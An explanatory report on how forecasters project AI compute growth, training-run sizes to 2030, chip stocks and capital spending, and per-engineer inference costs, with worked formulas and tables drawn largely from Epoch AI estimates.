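# Projections of future AI compute growth and inference spending per engineer

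## Units and quantities used in the forecasts

Projections of AI compute growth estimate how much computing power companies will install for artificial intelligence, and how much of it will go into building and running AI models. Forecasters base these estimates mostly on chip sales and investment plans. Projections of inference spending per engineer estimate what an employer will pay for the AI systems that each of its engineers uses. For these, they mostly use prices, usage records and budgets. The two projections constrain each other, because what customers pay for AI use must eventually cover the cost of the chips, and the supply of chips limits how much AI use anyone can sell.

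### Operations and chips

The smallest unit of computing in these forecasts is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Training produces a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Analysts measure the size of a training run in total FLOP. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A final run like this is only part of a developer's R&D compute, which also includes experiments and generating training data.

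FLOP/s, or operations per second, is a different unit that measures hardware speed. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) lists a rated peak of 7.2 × 10^17 operations per second for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips working on 4-bit numbers. At that speed, a thousand racks would complete all of Grok 4's training operations in about eight days. A real training run would take longer, because chips rarely reach their rated peak and the major labs commonly train with 8-bit numbers. As a rough rule, doubling the number of bits halves a chip's speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

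Chips differ so much in speed that a count of them means little, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). The H100 is the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most widely in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has a ratio of about 2.3, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 139,000 of its slower H20 chips to the Chinese market in the first quarter of 2024, equal to only about 21,000 H100e.

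H100e measures theoretical arithmetic speed. Producing text also depends on how fast chips can move data in and out of memory, so the amount of text they can produce can grow faster or slower than H100e. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports an example from November 2026: over a year, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6×, while its computing capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6×.

### Tokens, inference and coding agents

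Inference means running a trained model to produce output. The model reads and writes text in tokens, short chunks averaging roughly three quarters of an English word. For each token, every weight in use contributes one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about a trillion weights but uses only about 32 billion of them for any one token. Each token therefore takes about 64 billion FLOP, plus an amount that rises with the length of the text before it. Ignoring that additional amount, Kimi K2.6 could process nearly 8 quadrillion tokens with the FLOP used to train Grok 4.

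Sellers charge for tokens by type. Input tokens are what the model receives, such as a question, files and the conversation so far. Output tokens are what it generates, including the "thinking" that many models produce before they answer. Cached input tokens are text that the model has processed recently and whose results are still stored, so processing it again takes much less work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model's prices as $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million cached input tokens. These are API prices, the public rates for software that calls a model directly. They can differ from the seller's cost of producing the tokens and from the rates that large customers negotiate.

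The gap between $8 and $0.20 matters most for coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which carry out software tasks over many steps. An agent might read some files, change them, run the tests, look at what failed and try again, calling the model at each step. Claude Code sends the full conversation with every request, according to Anthropic's guide to the product's costs, so the same text goes to the model repeatedly.

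A raw count of "tokens used" is a poor guide to cost unless it separates full-price input, cached input and output. Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and files, makes 50 calls, and adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation between calls. By the last call the conversation is 69,000 tokens long, but the model has read 2.2 million tokens because it rereads the whole conversation on every call. At Fable 5.2's full input price, that reading would cost about $18. If each token is charged at full price the first time and at the cached price after that, it would cost about $1. Both figures exclude output and any charge for putting text into the cache.

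### Growth rates, stocks and flows

Some forecasters state growth as a factor per year and others as a doubling time. If a quantity multiplies by g each year, then

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. The top line, 12 × ln 2, is always 8.32. For growth of 3.4× a year, which is Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate for the world's inference capacity (the tokens per second that its chips can produce), ln g is 1.224 and the doubling time is 6.8 months. For 2.5× a year, ln g is 0.916 and the doubling time is 9.1 months. The formula also runs backwards, as g = 2^(12/T) for a doubling time of T months.

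| Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 32 months | 2.2× |
| 2.5× | 9.1 months | 16× |
| 3.4× | 6.8 months | 39× |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 125× |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 1,000× |

A projection that grows 3.4× a year will, after three years, be about two and a half times as large as one that grows 2.5× a year from the same starting point, so it matters whether a published rate describes the stock of compute or the flow. The stock is the total computing power of all AI chips sold or installed up to some date. The flow is the amount that buyers add in a period, such as a quarter. The 15 million H100e in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* is a stock. The 2 million H100e of Google's TPUs that the chip company Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 is a flow.

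The total stock of AI compute and the additions to it can grow at different rates for years. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023, while the total stock has grown about 3.3× a year on average since 2022. For example, if an industry installs 1 million H100e in its first year, 6 million in its second, and 2.5 times the previous year's amount in each year after that, its additions over the first four years are 1, 6, 15 and 37.5 million, and its stock is 1, 7, 22 and 59.5 million. The stock grows 7×, then 3.1×, then 2.7×, gradually approaching 2.5×. Projecting the stock's past average growth forward will therefore overshoot if additions have already slowed.

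Epoch AI's stock figures include chips that buyers have received but not yet switched on, and they do not subtract retired chips. Counting retired chips probably matters little at present growth rates, because when a stock grows 3.3× a year, chips more than two years old make up less than a tenth of it.

### The two identities

Both kinds of forecast rest on a multiplication that is true by definition. For compute it is:

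computing bought = money spent × computing per dollar

The spending in these forecasts is mostly capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets, in this case chips, data centres and power supply. Epoch AI measures price-performance for each quarter by dividing the total computing performance of all the chips sold by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. A chip's price alone can be misleading. For example, Nvidia's H100 cost about six times as much at its release in 2022 as the P100 had in 2016, but it is roughly a hundred times as fast, so it performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar.

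The amount of computing bought is spending on chips multiplied by performance per dollar, so its annual growth factor is the product of theirs. Performance per dollar has doubled about every two and a half years since the early 2010s, or grown about 1.3× a year. If that continues, spending on chips must grow about 1.9× a year for computing bought to grow 2.5× a year. On those figures, higher spending contributes more to growth than better chips, so a compute forecast depends largely on how much investment it assumes.

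The dollar figures in the two terms must cover the same costs. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a data centre in New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, at $35 billion for about 700,000 H100e, or $50,000 per H100e including buildings, servers and power equipment. Dividing the same $35 billion by $25,000, Epoch AI's price for an H100 chip alone, would double the estimate of computing. The identity also leaves out algorithmic efficiency. As methods improve, a given level of performance needs less computing, so a fixed amount of computing can do more each year.

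For engineers the identity is:

spending per engineer = tokens per engineer × average price per token

The average price per token depends on the mix of token types as well as the price list. Epoch AI models a typical coding request as 25,000 input tokens, 80% of them cached, and 1,000 output tokens. At Fable 5.2's prices, the fresh input costs 4 cents, the cached input 0.4 cents and the output 4 cents. The total is 8.4 cents for 26,000 tokens, or about $3.20 per million. Without caching, the same request would cost 24 cents.

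Spending on tokens can rise while the price per token falls. If the price falls tenfold and use rises thirtyfold, the bill triples. An engineer who used 10 million tokens a day at $3 per million paid $30 a day; with 300 million tokens at $0.30 per million, the daily bill is $90. Part of the increase in use may be a response to the lower price. Economists measure this response as the price elasticity of demand (the percentage rise in quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent). Use may also rise for other reasons, such as models becoming good enough for new kinds of work.

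Forecasters also have to choose which price to project. Price at fixed performance is the lowest price at which any model reaches a given benchmark score. Epoch AI finds that this price has fallen by between 9× and 900× a year, depending on the score. The price of the newest model can change much less. Fable 5.2, for example, costs 20% less per token than its predecessor, Fable 5.1. A company whose engineers always move to the newest model pays close to the newest model's price, so a projection of its bill based on price at fixed performance would be much too low.

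### What "spending per engineer" can mean

Published figures for daily AI spending per person range from about $13 to $23,000. The lower figure is Anthropic's mean for developers who use Claude Code at its business customers. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports the higher figure, which is the top of the range among researchers at OpenAI. The people and the work differ, but much of the gap comes from comparing a mean with a maximum.

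Usage is very uneven, so the mean is far above the median. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that in mid-August the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 of inference a day, and the 90th percentile user more than $7,000. The mean must therefore be above $900, since a tenth of the staff use at least $7,000 each and another four tenths at least $600. It is probably much higher. If usage followed a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which often fits skewed data), the mean would be about $3,800, six times the median. Heavy users can use so much more than the median because one person can run many agents at once. By June 2026, OpenAI staff at the 99th percentile of Codex usage were regularly running more than 60 hours of agent work in a day.

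A spending cap sets a maximum and gives little idea of typical spending. Apple reportedly allows some of its software engineers up to $300 of tokens a day, but a typical engineer with that cap could spend $10 or $250 a day.

The figures also use different denominators. Anthropic's $13 is per active day, so the average excludes days without use. The same guide gives $150 to $250 per developer per month, or $5 to $8 per calendar day. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. For Meta, the available figure is 60 trillion tokens in a month across 85,000 employees, many of whom are not engineers.

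Converting tokens into dollars requires choosing a price. Epoch AI calculates that Meta uses around a million output tokens per employee per day, plus the accompanying input. Assuming the mix of tokens in a typical coding request, that usage is worth about $12 a day at Kimi K2.6's prices, $60 at those of Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model from earlier in 2026, and $84 at Fable 5.2's. Meta may have paid a different amount. Claude Code's cost display can also differ from what users pay, because it multiplies token counts by standard list prices and ignores discounts. OpenAI likewise values its researchers' usage at API prices, although it runs the models itself and pays for chips and electricity instead. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI earns a gross margin of 50% on the models it sells. If so, the median researcher's $600 of daily usage costs the company about $300.

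## How the growth of training runs is forecast

Forecasters project the size of future training runs either by extending past growth or by estimating how large a run the supply of electricity, chips and data could support by a given year. Epoch AI has used both methods, and in 2024 the two produced almost the same estimate for 2030.

### Extrapolating the trend

Extrapolation starts with an estimate of the FLOP behind each past model. If the developer has published the model's size and the amount of training data, analysts use a simple formula:

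training compute ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

Training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token, two to process the token and about four to work out how to adjust the weight. Analysts can therefore estimate a run's compute from the number of weights and tokens. If those numbers are secret but the hardware is known, they instead multiply the number of chips by the peak speed of each chip, the length of the run and the fraction of peak speed that the chips reached.

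Training compute can be calculated both ways for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The model has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. According to Epoch AI, Meta used 16,000 H100s for 72 days. Each chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so together they could have performed 10^26 FLOP in that time. The two figures agree if the chips ran at a little under 40% of their peak, which is a normal rate.

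The analyst then chooses which models to count. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Epoch AI also follows a wider group of "notable" models, which are highly cited, state of the art, widely used or historically important. For either group, it fits a straight line to the logarithms:

log10(training compute) = a + b × year

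The growth factor is 10^b, so a slope of 0.7 means growth of 5× a year. The forecast is the same line, extended.

As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6×. Over four and a half years, 4× a year compounds to about 500-fold growth and 6× to about 3,200-fold. The interval covers only uncertainty about the past growth rate, not the chance that growth will speed up or slow down.

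The rate depends on which models the analyst includes and when the line starts, as these estimates by Epoch AI from 2024 show:

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| All notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4× | 1.5–11.8× |
| Ten largest | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Ten largest, without AlphaGo | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
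| Ten largest, with AlphaGo | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3× | 2.8–4.1× |
| All notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |

The estimated growth rate is 3.3× with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero included and 4.2× without them. DeepMind built these two systems to play the board game Go, and they used enormous amounts of computing for their time, mostly to simulate games. Including them therefore raises the starting point of the later trend and flattens it. The number of models in the frontier group matters much less. Epoch AI found fairly stable growth rates across every group size from 1 to 20.

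The fastest rates in the table probably reflect catching up. Language models started with far less training compute than the largest AI systems of 2017 and matched them around 2020, when their growth slowed to about 5× a year. Epoch AI tentatively offers a similar explanation for the slowdown among all frontier models around 2018. Before then, researchers used much less hardware than they could have bought, so they could scale up training runs quickly just by using more. Runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP required large dedicated clusters.

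Epoch AI also tested the method on past models. GPT-3, the largest model at the start of the decade, took 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Growth of 4–5× a year from there gives 4 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP by December 2023. Google released Gemini Ultra that month, and Epoch AI estimates that it took 5 × 10^25. This test is easier than a real forecast because the 4–5× rate comes partly from models that appeared after GPT-3. Using only earlier data, Epoch AI gets 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× for frontier models. With those rates, a forecaster in 2020 would have expected between about 2 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP by December 2023.

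### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

A training run can grow because the developer uses more chips, runs them for longer or buys faster ones. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each for frontier models since 2018:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 10th–90th percentile | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | about 41% |
| Length of run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | about 33% |
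| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | about 27% |

Because growth rates multiply, each factor's share of the total growth is calculated from the logarithm of its rate. The three factors' rates multiply to 3.6× a year, below the 4.2× that Epoch AI measures directly, because some models lack data on one or more of the factors. For models with data on all three, the product grows 4.3× a year. Developers may also have learned to run chips closer to their peak speed, but Epoch AI has figures for only 22 models and finds a gain of 1.1× a year.

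Run length is the factor most likely to stop growing. Suppose a developer wants to finish a model by a fixed date. Starting earlier allows more training time, but it also commits the developer to older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L achieves an amount of effective training proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3× a year and hardware price-performance 1.35×. That makes g equal to ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40 a year, and the best run length 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Faster progress in algorithms would make it shorter.

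Epoch AI finds that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020. It calculates that training time would reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Growth may already have stopped well short of the limit. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 Epoch AI report that Google DeepMind commissioned, cites reports that frontier runs have settled at around two months.

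If total growth is 5× a year and longer runs account for a factor of 1.4, growth would slow to 3.6× a year once runs stop lengthening. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3× a year. At that rate, a developer whose runs stay the same length and fit inside one data centre would still fall short of 5×. Training across several sites, as Google did for Gemini Ultra, could close the gap.

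### Forecasting by constraint

A trend line has no limit built into it. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI therefore asked how large a run would be technically possible by 2030. It considered four constraints, each of which sets a ceiling:

| Constraint | Expected supply or limit in 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 1 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
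| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 20 to 400 million H100e | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | delays in passing data between chips | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

The power estimate compares what a training run would need with what a developer could get. Training Llama 3.1 405B required 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as energy-efficient by 2030, a switch to 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and runs to last 3 times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 GW.

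On the supply side, Epoch AI started with about 40 GW of US data centre capacity and assumed it would grow 15% a year, to about 90 GW in 2030. Uses other than AI would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the best-supplied company had a third of this and put 80% of its share into one run, that run would have about 8 GW. The estimate is weak because subtracting a fixed 60 GW makes the remainder sensitive to the assumed growth rate. At 20% a year, total capacity would be about 120 GW, and the amount left for AI would double to 60 GW.

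Advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and the production of that memory limited the supply of chips. Manufacturers had been expanding packaging capacity by 30% to 100% a year, and Epoch AI projected that chip production would grow within the same range. It then subtracted the chips that would go to competing developers or be used for inference. In its median estimate, the equivalent of 100 million H100 GPUs would be available for training, enough for a run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP.

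The data ceiling has the widest range because it grows with the square of the amount of data, which is uncertain. Twice the data would allow four times the compute. Epoch AI used the "Chinchilla" rule, a finding by DeepMind researchers that training makes the best use of compute with about 20 tokens per weight. Under this rule, training compute in FLOP is 0.3 × tokens². The indexed web holds roughly 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, enough for about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. The top of the range assumes that images and video are as useful as text and that developers repeat the same data several times. Epoch AI left out synthetic data, meaning text that AI models write for training, although it thought this could raise the ceiling a great deal.

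Latency limits the size of training runs because a model has to finish learning from one batch of data before it starts the next. Each batch passes through the model's layers in order, and Epoch AI calculated that every layer adds at least 110 microseconds, however many chips share the work. Larger batches reduce the number needed, but beyond a certain size the model learns little more from them. The limit is so high that it is unlikely to matter before 2030.

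The lowest ceiling determines the largest possible run. Because all the ceilings are uncertain, Epoch AI drew each input from a probability distribution and linked inputs likely to move together, such as growth in chip production and in data centre power. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power likely to be the first limit and chips the second. The largest runs of 2024 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and growth of 4× a year for six years would also bring them to about 2 × 10^29. The constraints therefore seemed to allow the trend to continue to 2030, though with little room to spare on the central estimate. Epoch AI did not try to determine whether anyone would pay for such a run, which would need a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

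*AI in 2030*, published a year later, gave more weight to extrapolation. Epoch AI projected that the largest models of 2030 would take about 10^29 FLOP to train, half its earlier figure, but would need about 10 GW of power, up from 6 GW. The earlier calculation had assumed that training runs would become three times as long, which Epoch AI now doubted. A 2025 study by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the electricity industry, gave a range of 4 to 16 GW for the largest single run in 2030. The low end is several times the power demand of the largest aluminium smelters.

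In 2025, data also looked like less of a constraint, leaving investment as the largest uncertainty. Developers had begun training models to reason by having them attempt problems with checkable answers, which requires little human writing. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its R1 model this way using tens of millions of tokens of human-made material, from which the model produced trillions of tokens.

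*AI in 2030* also points to a slower-acting limit, the world's total AI computing capacity. In 2025 a frontier run occupied about 2.5% of that capacity while under way. If runs grow 4.5× a year at constant length and total capacity grows 2.3×, as the report assumed, a single run would occupy a quarter of all capacity after about three and a half years. If capacity grows 3.3× a year, its average since 2022, that would take more than seven years. Epoch AI expects that once the leading developers use a large share of the world's AI chips, their growth will also depend more directly on total chip production.

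### A worked example

A forecast "for 2030" can imply quite different growth rates depending on the month. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025, so reaching 2 × 10^29 requires 400-fold growth. The annual rate is

growth per year = 400^(1/years)

To reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP, a developer's largest training run would have to grow 3.8× a year if it gets there at the start of 2030, after 4.5 years, or 3.0× a year if it gets there at the end of 2030, after 5.5 years. Both rates are below the current trend of 5× a year. If that trend continued, the largest run would pass 2 × 10^29 FLOP in spring 2029 and reach 7 × 10^29 FLOP by the start of 2030, which is more than Epoch AI thought the power supply would probably allow.

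The required growth rate rises if growth pauses. If nobody had exceeded Grok 4's training compute by December 2026, developers would need to increase training compute about 7× a year from then to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the start of 2030, or 4.4× a year to reach it by the end of 2030.

### How many models will be this large

Regulators care about the number of large models as well as the size of the largest. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that might pose "systemic risks". Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many notable models will exceed various levels of training compute.

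The calculation begins with the largest run each year, which depends on investment, performance per dollar and run length. Epoch AI assumes that the other models will be spread out below the largest in roughly the pattern seen since 2010, with a few near the top and many far smaller. It then draws as many models from that distribution as it expects developers to release. The results for models above 10^26 FLOP are:

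| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models by start of 2027 | Models by start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

The counts of models above the threshold rise quickly because the threshold is fixed while the largest runs grow. Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26 FLOP, in February 2025. A run of that size would be about a two-thousandth of the 2 × 10^29 FLOP that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030. The investment figures combine extrapolation with a check on constraints. An early version of the median and aggressive scenarios implied an unreasonable demand for power, so Epoch AI reduced the spending in both.

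These projections count training runs, so a model and its later variants count as one. A law that counted each released version separately would cover more models.

### Testing the forecasts on recent models

The leading developers now publish little about their training runs, so it has become hard to tell whether new models follow the trend. Even for 2023, Epoch AI had training compute figures for only 44 of 70 notable models.

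Simple extrapolation clearly failed to predict the training compute of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Each full generation of GPT had used about 100 times the training compute of the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which had come out six months earlier.

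The reason was a change in how developers train models. Most of the computing used to go into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training, which shapes the model's behaviour, typically took about a hundredth as much. In late 2024 developers found that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding, made extra post-training far more useful. Epoch AI estimates that it could replace about nine tenths of pretraining at the same performance. For example, instead of spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, a developer could spend $20 million and $2 million.

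Reductions like this can temporarily hide the growth in training compute, but probably only once. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute used for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months, and further increases would then add substantially to total training compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

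The episode also showed that training compute can grow at different rates for the largest models and the best ones. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, while the largest runs kept growing about 5× a year. Some of those larger models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat smaller rivals.

Reinforcement learning makes it less clear what counts as one training run, because the model generates huge amounts of text as it trains, which is the same operation as inference. A developer may also use a large model to write training data for a small one. Counting the large model's training compute towards the small model's total could multiply the estimate, and Epoch AI leaves open whether analysts should do so. The 5× trend covers final training runs, not experiments, so a company's R&D compute can rise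 even when its newest model took less compute to train than the previous one. Epoch AI thinks this probably happened with GPT-5.

If the largest training run had grown 5× a year since Grok 4, in line with the trend, it should have reached nearly 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, or 3.5 × 10^27 at the low end of Epoch AI's interval for the growth rate. No known run comes close, and Grok 4 is still the largest on Epoch AI's list, but there seem to be no public FLOP estimates for GPT-6, Claude Mythos or Gemini 4. If Grok 4 were still the largest run, growth since GPT-3 would average only 3.1× a year.

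DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, an open model, is one of the few 2026 models with a usable figure for training compute. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that Magic, an AI company, matched it with about a fiftieth of the FLOP, or around half of what GPT-3 took. That implies roughly 8 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek's model, about a sixtieth of Grok 4's total. This estimate is weak evidence about the largest runs, since strong open models can come from runs that use far less compute.

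Developers have enough hardware for a training run large enough to match the trend. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis belonging to xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100e. If the company used the whole site for 100 days at 40% of peak speed, it could complete a run of about 5 × 10^27 FLOP with 16-bit numbers, roughly the size expected from the trend at the end of 2026. With 8-bit numbers, which H100s process twice as fast, the run could reach about 10^28 FLOP.

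There is also indirect evidence that pretraining has picked up again. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's measurements of perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) compares 13 OpenAI models tested on the same sample of the company's code. It finds that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen about seven times faster, by about 0.156 a year, since February 2026.

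Either a larger training run or better methods would lower perplexity. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that both happened. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and unused computing capacity within a few months. If that is right, part of the recent fall in perplexity is catch-up and won't continue at the same pace. The published figures aren't enough to determine how many FLOP the new models took.

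Perplexity also leaves out reinforcement learning, the part of training that has grown fastest. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

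## Chips, capital spending and the AI companies' share

Training and inference both draw on the world's supply of AI chips, so a long-range forecast of a developer's compute depends on how fast that supply is growing and what share of it the developer already uses.

### Estimating the stock from chip sales

Epoch AI estimates sales of each type of AI chip from the makers' revenue, other financial disclosures and analysts' reports, because there is no public register of the chips in use. It then converts the totals into H100e. For example, it estimates that Nvidia sold 541,000 B300 chips in the third quarter of 2025, for $23 billion at $43,000 each. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, that is 1.4 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.2 to 1.6 million. Companies' reporting periods often don't match calendar quarters, so Epoch AI assumes that sales are spread evenly within each period.

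The estimates are more reliable for some chip makers than others. Epoch AI gives no uncertainty interval for Amazon's Trainium2 chips, but is fairly confident that Amazon received more than 2 million of them in 2024 and 2025. It warns readers not to take its intervals for the Chinese company Huawei too literally. These weaknesses have a limited effect on the estimated total, because Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute.

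Buyers also need time to install the chips they buy. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running by then if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. The cloud company CoreWeave reported installation times of around three months in May 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year. Chip companies may also record a sale before a cloud company receives the hardware, for instance when they sell to a server manufacturer.

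In early 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the stock had grown 3.3× a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7× to 4.1×, by fitting a trend to quarterly sales. This figure includes the surge of 2023 and is higher than the 2.5× annual growth in additions since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had begun shipping Rubin, its next generation, but had not yet recorded any Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July.

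### Why the growth of additions matters more

A short formula gives the speed at which the growth of the stock approaches that of additions. Suppose the stock grew by a factor G last year and additions grow by a factor g each year. Last year's additions then make up 1 − 1/G of the present stock, and this year's will be g times as large, so

this year's growth of the stock = 1 + g × (1 − 1/G)

The stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so two thirds of the year-end stock was less than a year old. If additions grow 2.5× a year, the formula gives growth of 2.67× in 2026, 2.56× in 2027 and 2.52× in 2028. The 2026 result is close to the 2.6× growth over a year that Epoch AI reported in November 2026.

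Starting from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, the two growth rates lead to very different stocks:

| End of year | Additions grow 2.5× a year | Stock grows 3.3× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 53 million H100e | 66 million H100e |
| 2027 | 137 million | 218 million |
| 2028 | 345 million | 719 million |
| 2029 | 866 million | 2.4 billion |

By the end of 2028, the higher projection is about twice the lower one. The lower rate is the better basis for a forecast. It is also closer to the longer record for Nvidia's chips alone, where Epoch AI finds growth of about 2.3× a year since 2019.

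### Forecasting supply from capital spending

A second way to forecast additions is to multiply the growth in spending by the growth in computing per dollar. Most of the spending comes from the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest networks of data centres. Five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

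Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to these five companies' cash payments for property and equipment from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, and found growth of about 70% a year. With price-performance improving about 30% a year, new capacity should grow by

1.7 × 1.3 = 2.2× a year

The measured rate is higher, at about 2.5× a year since 2024 and 2.7× in 2025. One likely reason is that capex also covers buildings, power equipment and, in Amazon's case, a retail business, so spending on AI chips can grow faster than the total. Companies other than the five hyperscalers also buy chips.

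The amount of computing a dollar buys also depends on the mix of chips. Epoch AI estimates that in the fourth quarter of 2025, Amazon's Trainium2 provided 1.9 times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, and Google's TPU v6e 2.5 times as much. These two chips accounted for about 5% of that quarter's spending and about 11% of the computing. Part of their advantage comes from how Epoch AI measures cost. For TPUs it uses what Google pays its suppliers, but for Nvidia's chips it uses the price customers pay. It plans to adjust the TPU figure now that Google sells the chips to outside customers such as Anthropic.

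Capex has also recently grown faster than 70% a year. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. With 30% better price-performance, that would increase new capacity 2.4×, almost the measured rate. Growth over a longer period closely matches the 70% trend. The four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024 and expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, an increase of 1.7× a year.

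Spending may grow more slowly in 2027. The companies have promised increases without giving figures, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely, which would be 37% more than in 2026. Continuing the 70% trend would require about $1.24 trillion. If all buyers increased spending by 37% and chips became 30% more cost-effective, additions of compute would grow 1.8× and the world's stock of compute about 2.1×.

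However, recent forecasts of capital spending have been too low. According to The Next Web (2026), Wall Street's consensus forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. A similar revision for 2027 would put spending well above the 70% trend.

### How fast the leading developers are growing

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its total data centre power over several years. It had about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, roughly tripling each year.

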